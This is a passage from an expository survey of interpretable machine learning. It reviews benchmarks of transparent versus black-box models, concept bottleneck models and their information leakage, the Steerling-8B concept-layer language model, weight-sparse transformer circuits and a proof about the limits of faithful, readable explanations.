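| RuleFit | 3.85 | 0.9003 | 0.9289 | 131 |
| IAIML-A | 3.85 | 0.8980 | 0.9151 | 120 |
| IAIML-R | 4.55 | 0.9002 | 0.9259 | 122 |

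The EBM's first place depends on the synthetic datasets, which Krishnamoorthy designed to test how models handle interactions between features. On real data, LightGBM leads by a negligible 0.0014. The result still favours Rudin, and it comes from a researcher who was promoting a rival to the EBM. The three compact methods are only 0.9 to 1.1 AUC points behind LightGBM on the real datasets, but even these models have more than a hundred components, compared with three rules in the CORELS list.

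*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (Gkolemis, Kavouras and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap on some tasks. Its model, CALM, replaces heat maps with several curves for the same feature, each valid under a stated condition. For example, a model of bicycle rentals has one curve for the hour of the day on working days and another for days off. The researchers counted a win only when the difference between two models exceeded the variation between repeated tests. XGBoost beat CALM on 11 of 14 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, and on 4 of 10 classification datasets, where the task is to predict a category.

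The same division appears in the comparison between XGBoost and a plain additive model with no interactions. XGBoost was ahead on 12 of the 14 regression datasets but on only 5 of the 10 classification datasets. Where XGBoost was ahead, CALM typically closed about a third of the gap. Regression and classification may differ because a classifier has to place each case on the correct side of a boundary, so a slightly inaccurate curve often does no harm, whereas every inaccuracy counts when predicting a number. Predicting reoffending or loan default is a yes-or-no task, the kind on which Rudin's claim is best supported.

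*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* by Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) is a much larger benchmark, with 216 real datasets and 16 transparent methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, with four appearing in both groups. It shows how much the choice of transparent model matters, but it cannot test whether transparent models match black boxes because it includes none. EBMs did best overall. In regression, symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came close to them, while ordinary linear models were near the bottom. A researcher who tried only a linear model would greatly overestimate how much accuracy is lost by using a transparent model. In classification, the methods other than EBMs had no stable order, except that naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did poorly.

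Billa and colleagues also tested GOSDT, which searches for provably optimal small decision trees much as CORELS searches for rule lists. Its trees were considerably smaller than those built one split at a time and almost as accurate, but training took roughly a hundred times longer. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more effort to build, but argues that the effort is worthwhile to avoid a flawed decision. None of these three benchmarks tested CORELS itself. They support the claim that accurate additive models often exist for yes-or-no predictions from tables, but they don't show how often three rules are enough.

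### How large a transparent model can be

On average, Krishnamoorthy's EBMs had nearly twice as many components as the XGBoost models, which makes it questionable to call the EBMs transparent. But the study counted the end points of the trees for XGBoost, and the cells in the tables behind the curves and heat maps for EBMs. A curve with 100 small steps counts as 100 components, yet a person can take it in at a glance. A single prediction uses only one cell from each curve or map. With 10 curves and 15 maps, someone could slowly simulate the model, in Lipton's sense, for one applicant, checking the bank's estimate by looking up 25 numbers and adding them.

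General questions, such as whether lower credit use always improves the estimate, are harder for the applicant to answer. In an additive model without pair terms, she can check this by looking at one curve. If credit use also appears in several heat maps, she has to check the curve against every row of every map. In the bicycle model of Gkolemis and colleagues, the version with pair terms has one curve and seven heat maps that involve the hour of the day. Moving from 8 am to 10 am on a working day lowered its prediction by between 257 and 430 rentals for most records, depending on the other features, while CALM's prediction fell by 353 for all of them.

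Pair terms also leave no unique answer to how much one feature contributed, because each value in a heat map belongs to two features jointly. Gkolemis and colleagues note that splitting it requires a post-hoc method such as SHAP. An additive model with many overlapping pairs can therefore bring back the reliance on post-hoc explanations that transparent models are supposed to avoid. In a test with 25 participants, people answered 54 per cent of questions about the effect of the hour correctly with CALM's curves and 34 per cent with the heat maps. The order of the two models was not balanced, so practice may account for part of the difference. Whether readable models improve actual decisions is a separate question.

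Rudin doubts that one definition can cover every field. She treats transparency as a spectrum and, for structured data, often uses sparsity as a guide, citing psychological research that people can handle about seven items at once. This is a reasonable position for a designer, but a regulator who has to approve or reject a model needs something more definite. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a test. They represent a model as a graph of operations through which the data flow. For each part of the graph, someone must state what it does and provide evidence, such as a derivation or an experiment. A model is inherently explainable if there is an explanation that meets four conditions:

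- every statement about an individual part is valid;
- the statements together cover every operation in the model;
- further statements, also backed by evidence, explain how the parts combine;
- the final statement covers the whole model from inputs to outputs.

The CORELS list easily meets the conditions. Each part is a rule whose behaviour anyone can verify by reading it, and one more statement explains that the first applicable rule decides the prediction. For an EBM, the explainer has to describe each curve (for example, as rising until 50 and then falling) and each heat map, then explain that the model adds the results. The third condition excludes an account that describes the effects of age and blood pressure separately but omits whether the model adds or multiplies them. It would also exclude most feature attributions, which state how important a feature is but not how the model uses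 it.

The test sets no limit on size. A model with thousands of terms can pass if someone explains all of them in language that the intended audience understands. Merry and colleagues say this is why a large regression model may fail while a sparse neural network passes. They applied the test to PREDICT, a cardiovascular risk model used by doctors in New Zealand, and concluded that it is inherently explainable. However, evidence counts only if the audience accepts that kind of evidence, so two regulators could reach different verdicts on the same model. Merry and colleagues also describe the test as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that has not passed may still be explainable. The sensible way for a regulator to use the test is to require the firm to produce the explanation before deploying the model.

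### Objections to the courtroom example

Critics can object that both models predict arrest, while courts care about crime. An arrest depends on the police as well as the defendant. Someone who commits another crime and escapes detection is recorded as not reoffending, while a person in a heavily policed district is more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour. Equal accuracy on the Broward County data could therefore mean that both models are equally misleading about crime. Rudin's experience with the electrical grid suggests that readable models help people find mistakes in their data. But this works for mistakes that produce strange rules, and the three rules don't show how the police decided whom to arrest.

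A model can also be easy to read and still be unfair. In 1928, the criminologist Ernest Burgess devised a points table for predicting parole violations that counted being a "recent immigrant" against a prisoner. The first rule of the CORELS list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no criminal record but not for a woman of the same age and record. The second rule changes the prediction for a woman with three prior offences from no arrest to arrest on her 21st birthday, although her record is the same.

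Rudin replies that people can detect and debate unfairness more easily when they can read the model, and these examples support her, since anyone can find them in a few minutes. But as she notes, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the list may make more false predictions of arrest for one group than for another without mentioning race. Readers can't detect this from the rules alone. They have to compare the predictions with what happened to people in each group, which is also possible for a secret score. Merry and colleagues stress that an explanation can be complete and correct for a model that is wrong about the world.

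Companies have a commercial reason to resist transparency, as nobody will pay a licence fee for three short rules. Rudin considers this the hardest obstacle and thinks only policy can overcome it. Besides the possible ban on unnecessary black boxes, she suggests paying the developers of a public model a lump sum and then releasing the model. She also thinks secrecy gives companies less incentive to be careful, because they still earn revenue when a typing error keeps someone in prison.

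Defenders of secrecy add that people will manipulate a model once they know how it works. This argument is weak against the CORELS list, because defendants cannot change their age or erase past offences, but it is stronger in lending. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should improve only when the person becomes more creditworthy, but Lipton's example of asking for a higher credit limit shows that such a score is hard to design. If the bank published its points table, it would have to revise the table when applicants learned such tricks.

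The evidence so far comes from tabular data and may not carry over to images or text. A rule about a single pixel means nothing, because the same bird can appear anywhere in a photograph. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into them. Her example is a network that Chen, Li and colleagues trained to identify birds. It learns typical parts of each species from the training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. For a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the image resemble these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the original networks they were built from.

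The prototypes and the weighted sum are part of the computation, so people learn more from them than from a heat map added afterwards. In another of Rudin's examples, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" were almost identical for the same photograph of a dog. But the prototype network still uses many opaque layers to measure how similar two image parts are. A user can see that it matched a bird's throat with a sparrow's throat, but not whether it did so because of colour, texture or the lighting in the photograph. This makes it less transparent than the CORELS list, where people can inspect every step. Other researchers have tried to build neural networks whose internal parts have meanings people can name, or to train networks with so few connections that people can read their mechanisms.

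## Concept bottleneck models

Unlike the bird network in Rudin's example, a concept bottleneck model first uses the photograph to predict concepts that people can name, such as wing colour and beak shape. It then predicts the species from those concepts alone. Researchers built such systems for faces and animals around 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea with deep networks and studied what happens when an expert corrects the predicted concepts.

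### Two functions and three ways to train them

The first function, *g*, turns an input *x* into a list of concept scores, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*). The second, *f*, turns the scores into a prediction, so the whole model is

*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

Because *f* never receives the photograph, two photographs with identical scores must get the same label. Koh and colleagues build *g* by resizing one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one neuron per concept. They need training examples for which people have supplied both the true concepts *c* and the correct label *y*. The combined loss is

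Σ [ *L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ Σⱼ *L*_C(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ) ],

where the outer sum runs over the examples and the inner one over the concepts. *L*_Y penalises wrong labels, *L*_C penalises wrong concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

Joint training minimises this loss by adjusting both functions at once. Sequential training fits *g* to the concepts first, then trains *f* on the scores that *g* produces. Independent training fits *g* in the same way but trains *f* on the true concepts. After independent training, *f* still receives scores from *g* when the model is used, so its inputs differ from those it was trained on. Errors in predicting the label affect *g* only in joint training, which can move a score away from the true concept if this improves the label prediction.

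### Correcting a bird

Suppose a model has to distinguish two North American birds, the scarlet tanager and the summer tanager. Males of both species are red, but the scarlet tanager has black wings. With invented weights, *f* might compute

scarlet = 2 × (red belly) + 3 × (black wings)

summer = 3 × (red belly) − 2 × (black wings)

and choose the species with the higher total. In a photograph of a scarlet tanager, leaves cover most of the wing, and *g* gives 0.9 for "red belly" and 0.1 for "black wings". The totals are 2.1 for scarlet and 2.5 for summer, so the model picks the wrong species. A birdwatcher notices a black wing tip between the leaves and changes the second score to 1. The totals become 4.8 and 0.7, and the label changes to scarlet tanager. She didn't have to know the species herself.

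She could also change a score to see whether the label depends on it. This would show only how the model behaves because, as Koh and colleagues point out, a concept can help to predict a label without causing it. For example, swelling might help to predict arthritis without causing it.

### Results on birds and knees

They tested the design on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts, and on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The label for each X-ray was a grade of osteoarthritis from 0 to 3. The table gives the share of birds misidentified and the root mean square error of the predicted grade.

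| Model | Birds: wrong species | Knees: error in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. But knees are a favourable case, because radiologists use much the same concepts to assign the grade. On birds, the joint model came within 2.4 percentage points of the ordinary network, while the other two were more than six points behind.

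The bottleneck models got about 3 per cent of the bird concepts wrong. Probes used to read the same concepts from the ordinary network got 9 per cent wrong, which suggests that training a network to represent a concept is easier than finding the concept there later. The bottleneck also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. When the researchers paired each species with one type of scenery in training and another in the test, the ordinary network misidentified 62.7 per cent of birds and the joint model 48.2 per cent.

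To simulate an expert, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the recorded true values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on birds also rose substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of related concepts. The simulated expert never made a mistake, and the bird labels gave it a further advantage. Individual annotations were unreliable, so the researchers gave all birds of a species the same concepts by majority vote. If most crows were annotated with black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow. The "true" values therefore contained information about the species. A network trained on these labels could even recognise the species first and then list its usual attributes without looking at the wing.

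The models that were most accurate without corrections did not gain the most from them. Independent models benefited more from corrections than joint ones. One joint knee model, trained with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, became slightly less accurate when the true concept values replaced its predicted scores. Its *f* had evidently learned to use scores that measured something other than the concepts they were named after.

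### Leakage

A score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than a yes or a no. Suppose two species both have yellow wings, and the model's "yellow wing" score is 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second. With a cut-off of 0.5, both count as having yellow wings, so the concept "yellow wing" doesn't distinguish them for a reader, but *f* can use the difference in scores to tell them apart. Researchers call this extra information in the scores leakage.

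*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the scores add about the label when the yes-or-no concepts are already known:

leakage = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*),

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty, here in bits. If the two species are equally common, knowing that the wings are yellow leaves one bit of uncertainty. If the scores 0.9 and 0.6 always separate the species, they remove all of it, and the leakage is one bit. If each score points to the right species only 80 per cent of the time, 0.72 bits remain and the leakage is 0.28 bits.

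Leakage can also make a true correction lead to a wrong prediction. A birdwatcher who confirms that the second bird's wing is yellow, and raises the score for yellow wings from 0.6 to 1, makes the model more likely to predict the first species.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) compared models that had a single-concept bottleneck with an oracle given only the true value of that concept. If the concept score contained only information about the concept, the bottleneck models should not have predicted the label better than the oracle. The jointly trained model outperformed the oracle, while the independent and sequential models performed about as well as it did.

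*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) shows that separate training doesn't fully prevent leakage. In one example, the task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the only concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5". If all ten digits are equally common, yes-or-no answers allow an accuracy of at most 60 per cent, because they identify the 4s and 5s but leave the model to guess on the other digits. The graded scores contain much more information, since a detector for 4s responds differently to a 9 and a 0. Even concepts unrelated to the task leaked information, and the leakage grew as the researchers added more random concepts.

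The reason is that a graded score reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between yes and no, and several of these distances together help locate the input. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the scores as a projection that preserves some of the data's structure. This may explain why the sequential model with one concept looked safe.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage. In task leakage, the "yellow wing" score contains information about the species that the wing colour does not. In inter-concept leakage, the score contains information about another concept, such as beak shape. Inter-concept leakage makes it hard to attribute a prediction to one concept, even if the concepts together are sufficient for the task.

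### Remedies and their cost

The most direct remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before *f* receives it, as in one of the settings that *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compares. Rounding removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.6, but also real uncertainty, so a barely visible wing counts as much as one in full view.

Independent training keeps the graded scores but prevents *f* from learning to use the extra information in their exact values. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), this method gives the closest match between scores and human meaning but loses some accuracy. In the bird experiment, accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower than with joint training. Koh and colleagues also tried a joint model in which *f* received probabilities instead of unbounded raw scores. Corrections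 then worked better, but the error rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent. Part of the joint model's original advantage may have come from leakage, in which case some loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, object to the term "bottleneck" because training a score to predict a concept does not stop it from encoding other information. They add a penalty to the loss that encourages each score to retain only information about its own concept. Developers need a reliable measure of this extra information, or leakage, to check whether such a remedy has worked. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose one based on information theory, but they validated it mainly on synthetic data, and its stability depends on which classifier they use for the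 estimate.

Other designers worry more about what the bottleneck leaves out. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a strict bottleneck may discard useful information that the listed concepts don't cover, and describes designs that add an unnamed channel beside the concepts. The label then no longer depends only on the named concepts. Koh and colleagues had warned that such a channel also makes it impossible to correct a concept cleanly, because the channel may contain its own version of that concept.

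### A language model with a concept layer

Hand labelling limits concept bottleneck models to fields where somebody will pay for it. *Graph Integrated Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) uses a language model to write the list of concepts for an image classifier. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) drops the list and has a text model learn its own concept dimensions at several layers. Someone then has to work out what each dimension means, a problem that named concepts were supposed to avoid.

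Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, applies the idea on a much larger scale. Guide Labs claims in its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that it is the first interpretable model that can trace any word fragment it generates to the input, to human concepts and to its training data. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain how they built it. They used another language model to attach short tags to 44 million passages of text. They then grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, removed incoherent groups and duplicates, and kept 33,732 named concepts. A smaller model then labelled the training text with these concepts.

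An ordinary language model chooses each word fragment from a list of numbers called the hidden state, *h*. Steerling-8B divides it into three parts,

*h* = *k* + *u* + ε,

where *k* is the sum of the named concepts that are active, *u* is the sum of unnamed concepts that the model learned for itself, and ε is whatever remains. The last step of the model is linear, so the score of each possible word fragment splits exactly into the same three parts. A score of 10 might consist of 3 from named concepts, 5.8 from unnamed ones and 1.2 from the remainder.

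The split is exact because ε is defined as the difference. If the model gave a named concept the wrong score, ε would offset the error and the output would stay the same. Madsen and colleagues counter this by randomly dropping parts of ε during training, so that the model relies on it less. They also tried removing ε entirely, but the model lost too much ability. In the version before instruction training, concepts account for 87.6 per cent of the total size of the contributions. That figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it does not measure how much of an output a person could trace to named ones.

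On seven standard benchmarks, this version averaged 51.6 per cent, compared with 48.2 for Llama 2 7B, 60.0 for Llama 3 8B and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. The other models date from 2023 to 2025, and Madsen and colleagues estimate that they used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. After instruction training, the gap was wider on a different set of six benchmarks, where Steerling-8B scored 33.6 and Llama 3 8B scored 55.4. These comparisons cannot separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of less training. The researchers therefore also trained smaller models with and without the layer, and concluded that it reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed with scale.

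### How the developers checked the concepts

Madsen and colleagues showed nine annotators words typical of the passages with a given concept and asked whether the words formed a recognisable idea. The annotators said they did in 55 per cent of responses. In a second round, covering 34 concepts, machine-written concept names averaged 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the words, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. This is good evidence that the names suit the texts, but neither round tested the scores inside Steerling-8B.

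The concept scores have a reported loss of 0.002, averaged over all the concepts. This is weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because the labelling model assigns only about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each passage. By a rough calculation, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also have a loss of about 0.002. In a more informative check, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the words that the concept makes more likely. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. Neither check would detect the kind of leakage in the "yellow wing" example.

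Steering is the nearest equivalent of an expert's correction. The researchers push the hidden state towards a concept and check whether the text changes to match. In the first full version, roughly a third of concepts never activated, however strongly they steered. After extra training on steering, the steered model expressed concepts more strongly than the earlier version did when prompted for them (1.25 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but its text was less fluent (1.06 against 1.59).

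The developers made all these measurements themselves. In a forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, an outside reader objects that training scores to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The steering results partly answer this objection, since steering a concept often changes the text, but they do not show that the concept causes the text the model writes without steering. Outsiders can investigate further because Guide Labs released the model. In Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, a developer ran it on a desktop machine.

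Suppose the bank's network read the refused loan applicant's bank statements, scored them for "stable income" and "careful spending", and decided from those two scores alone. With this strict bottleneck, which has no remainder or unnamed concepts, she could see which score had led to the refusal, dispute it with her payslips and check that the decision followed from the numbers. Steerling-8B cannot give her this. Her postcode could affect the outcome only through the scores, but it would still do so if the network had learned to give 0.6 for "stable income" to people in one district and 0.9 to people with the same income in another.

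## Language models trained with sparse weights

A concept layer labels some of the numbers inside a network, but the layers that compute those numbers stay as opaque as before. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI have tried to make the computation itself readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they report training small language models with nearly all of the connections removed, then searching for the few connections that perform a given task.

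A weight is a number that sets how strongly one part of a network affects another. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function to produce its activation. In an ordinary, dense network, almost every weight differs from zero, so a neuron with 2,000 inputs depends on nearly all of them. Its activation also rarely corresponds to a single concept. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, regard superposition as an expected result of training densely connected networks and argue that it will keep obstructing any approach that does not address it in the design.

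Gao and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and typically reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, training can no longer spread a concept over hundreds of neurons.

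### How the network closes a quotation

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm learns which nodes to keep on and which to switch off. A node is a neuron or one of the channels that carry numbers between layers. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input. The algorithm looks for the smallest set of active nodes that keeps the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 per cent. Those nodes and the non-zero weights connecting them form the circuit.

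In one task, the model has to close a string in code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It starts with two neurons in an early layer. One is a quote detector, which is positive at either kind of opening mark. The other is a type classifier, which is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.

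The second part is an attention head, the component a transformer uses to move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In this circuit, each earlier position has two numbers, a key and a value, and the current position has a query. The head averages the values, giving most weight to positions where query times key is large. The key comes from the quote detector, the value comes from the type classifier, and the query is a positive constant.

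Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query is 1 and that the key is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at 19 other positions. The opening mark then gets an attention weight of *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + 19), or about 0.89. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other values are 0, the head outputs +0.89 for a double mark and −0.89 for a single one. A positive output makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative output makes a closing single mark more likely.

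A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the preceding text and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets in 10 positions give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. From this explanation, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

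### Circuit size, capability and cost

To compare sparse and dense training, the researchers pruned a sparse and a dense model that predicted code about equally well. At any given loss on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. The researchers also tested whether a circuit was sufficient and necessary for its task. Freezing everything outside the circuit preserved performance, while freezing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

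For a network of fixed total size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improved both. But Gao and colleagues say they have not found a way to keep the model interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

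Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics chips multiply large blocks of adjacent numbers, and scattered non-zero weights do not form such blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues think that even specially built chips could not close the gap, and that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

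They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", simple maps that translate activations between the models at each layer. In one test, the input contained a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's type classifier to its value for a single mark, translated the change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, and the researchers describe the results as preliminary.

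### Do the circuits show what the model does?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on children's stories and largely reproduced the finding of smaller circuits, though the advantage was slight on one of three tasks. He then found that pruning can produce a circuit for something the model does not do. In a nonsense task, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

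Another of Drori's tasks used sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The two people always had opposite genders in the sentences used for pruning, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender, and the full model got 81 per cent of those sentences right. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely on the same-gender sentences. They therefore cannot be what the full model was using, which means the pruning data were not enough to identify its circuit.

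Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. When the pruning algorithm switches off most of a network, the remaining nodes can behave differently. He found one that responded to female names in the pruned circuit but to male names in the full model. A reader of his post suggested switching off random or adversarially chosen groups of nodes, so that a circuit cannot depend on one convenient combination of switched-off nodes.

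His results do not transfer directly to OpenAI's circuits, because he set the deleted nodes to zero, not to their averages. He chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, and later wrote that averages might have been more faithful. The bracket circuit also passed a test that his circuits failed, by predicting mistakes that the full model then made. But Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits do not meet a stricter standard, under which one could replace an irrelevant node's value with any value it takes on ordinary text, not only its average.

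Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid pruning by studying one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero, record where the predictions change across a large body of text, and have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. The rule for one weight in OpenAI's model covers the Python keywords "import" and "from".

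To test a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies. For example, if removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it where the rule applies brings the increase down to 0.0002, the rule has recovered 80 per cent of the effect. A rule passes if restoring the weight where it applies recovers at least 75 per cent of the effect, restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25 per cent, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. It also has to do well on average over ten samples of new text.

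In OpenAI's sparse model, 15 per cent of the sampled non-zero weights had such a rule. In the cleanest comparison, between two of Drori's models with the same architecture and training text, the figures were 9.6 per cent for the sparse model and 1.5 per cent for the dense one. The figure for Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, was 0.4 per cent. The ranking stayed the same whichever language model wrote the rules, although the percentages moved by up to about 30 points. This supports Drori's view that the training may be sound even if the pruning is not. Still, at least 85 per cent of the sampled weights had no rule that passed, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. The rules also cover only a few neighbouring word fragments, so the method would miss a weight that depends on, say, whether a passage is about a person.

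### A proof about description length

When leogao (2025) announced *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* on the Alignment Forum, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons. The paper acknowledges that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In a related proof, Suzuki and Wang (2026) argue in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that four conditions cannot all hold: the environment is complex, the AI performs well, people can interpret the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful.

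The proof replaces each condition with something measurable. The complexity of an answer *y* to an input *x* is its Kolmogorov complexity *C*(*y* | *x*), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. Performance is the probability *Q*(*y* | *x*) that the model gives to the right answer. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can calculate all the model's probabilities from it, as precisely as anyone likes. Interpretability is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang use a necessary condition for it, which is that the explanation must be short enough to read. The argument then has four steps:

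1. Because the explanation is completely faithful, a computer can recover the model's probabilities from it.
2. Given those probabilities, a standard coding method assigns short codes to likely answers and long codes to unlikely ones. The right answer gets a code of about −log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*) bits.
3. The explanation, this code and a fixed decoder together form a program that produces the right answer.
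4. No program that does this can be shorter than *C*(*y* | *x*), because that is the length of the shortest one.

If the explanation is *ℓ* bits long, it follows that

−log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*) + *ℓ* + 2 log₂(*ℓ* + 1) ≥ *C*(*y* | *x*) + constant.

The second logarithm is the small amount added to mark where the explanation ends, and the constant is the same for every model and every answer. The inequality also holds on average over all inputs.

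Suppose a huge list of questions counts as one input, and the shortest program for the right answers has 10 billion bits. If a good model's probabilities shorten the code for the answers to 2 billion bits, any completely faithful explanation of the model needs about 8 billion bits. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year.

### What the proof means for transparent models

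Because a transparent model is its own explanation, the inequality applies to the length of the model. In a sufficiently complex environment, a transparent model must be either too long to read or inaccurate. Its designer can't shorten the explanation by making it less faithful to the model, as someone explaining a black box afterwards can.

Sparse weights do not remove this difficulty. By a rough calculation, a model with ten million non-zero weights of 16 bits each takes about 270 million bits to store, including the positions of the weights. Reading them without a break would take 25 days. The quotation circuit is short because its task is so simple. It therefore does not conflict with the proof, and it is not evidence that a readable model could handle all of Python.

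The proof gives a much weaker bound for the bank. When the output is only "approve" or "refuse", *C*(*y* | *x*) can never exceed a small constant, so the inequality permits a very short explanation. Applying the inequality to thousands of decisions at once raises the bound, but only to the extent that repayment follows patterns that no short program captures. Complexity that comes from chance does not raise it. For example, a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but "every sequence is equally likely" is a short and completely faithful explanation of the best possible model. That model assigns every sequence a very low probability, so the first term of the inequality accounts for the complexity. Suzuki and Wang answer that this does not happen in general.

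Whether language contains enough patterns of the other kind is an empirical question. Nobody can settle it by calculation, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. Suzuki and Wang point out that programs wrote poor text until very large models arrived, which makes their assumption plausible for chatbots but does not prove it.

Length is also an imperfect proxy for interpretability. A long explanation might be readable if it is regular, but they reply that anyone could then compress it into a short one. However, a long explanation can be useful without being regular if people can look up the part they need, as in an encyclopedia. For example, someone checking one prediction of a large additive model needs only a few of its thousands of entries. The proof doesn't rule out long explanations that are well indexed, because it only rules out short complete ones.

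Suzuki and Wang acknowledge two limits. First, they treat only complete faithfulness. The inequality doesn't show how long an explanation must be if it is right 99 per cent of the time, or right about everything that matters for one purpose, so a nearly faithful explanation could be much shorter. Second, they ignore computing time. The rules of chess, with an instruction to search every possible game, are a short program for perfect play, but no person or computer could finish running it. An explanation that people could follow in a reasonable time might therefore have to be longer than the proof requires, which makes the outlook for transparent models worse.

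### Design, partial transparency and post-hoc study

Seet and colleagues want to extend transparency by design to hardware. They argue that fast communication between chips encourages densely connected models, so they propose more powerful units that exchange less information, which would keep each function in one place. They expect such systems to compete only on smaller datasets, and think companies would adopt them only if they also saved energy. Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. These would not replace larger models, but if the same kinds of circuit recur in dense networks, researchers would know what to look for. In a later forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train a special model a downside of the method, but accepts it because the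 circuits are so clean.

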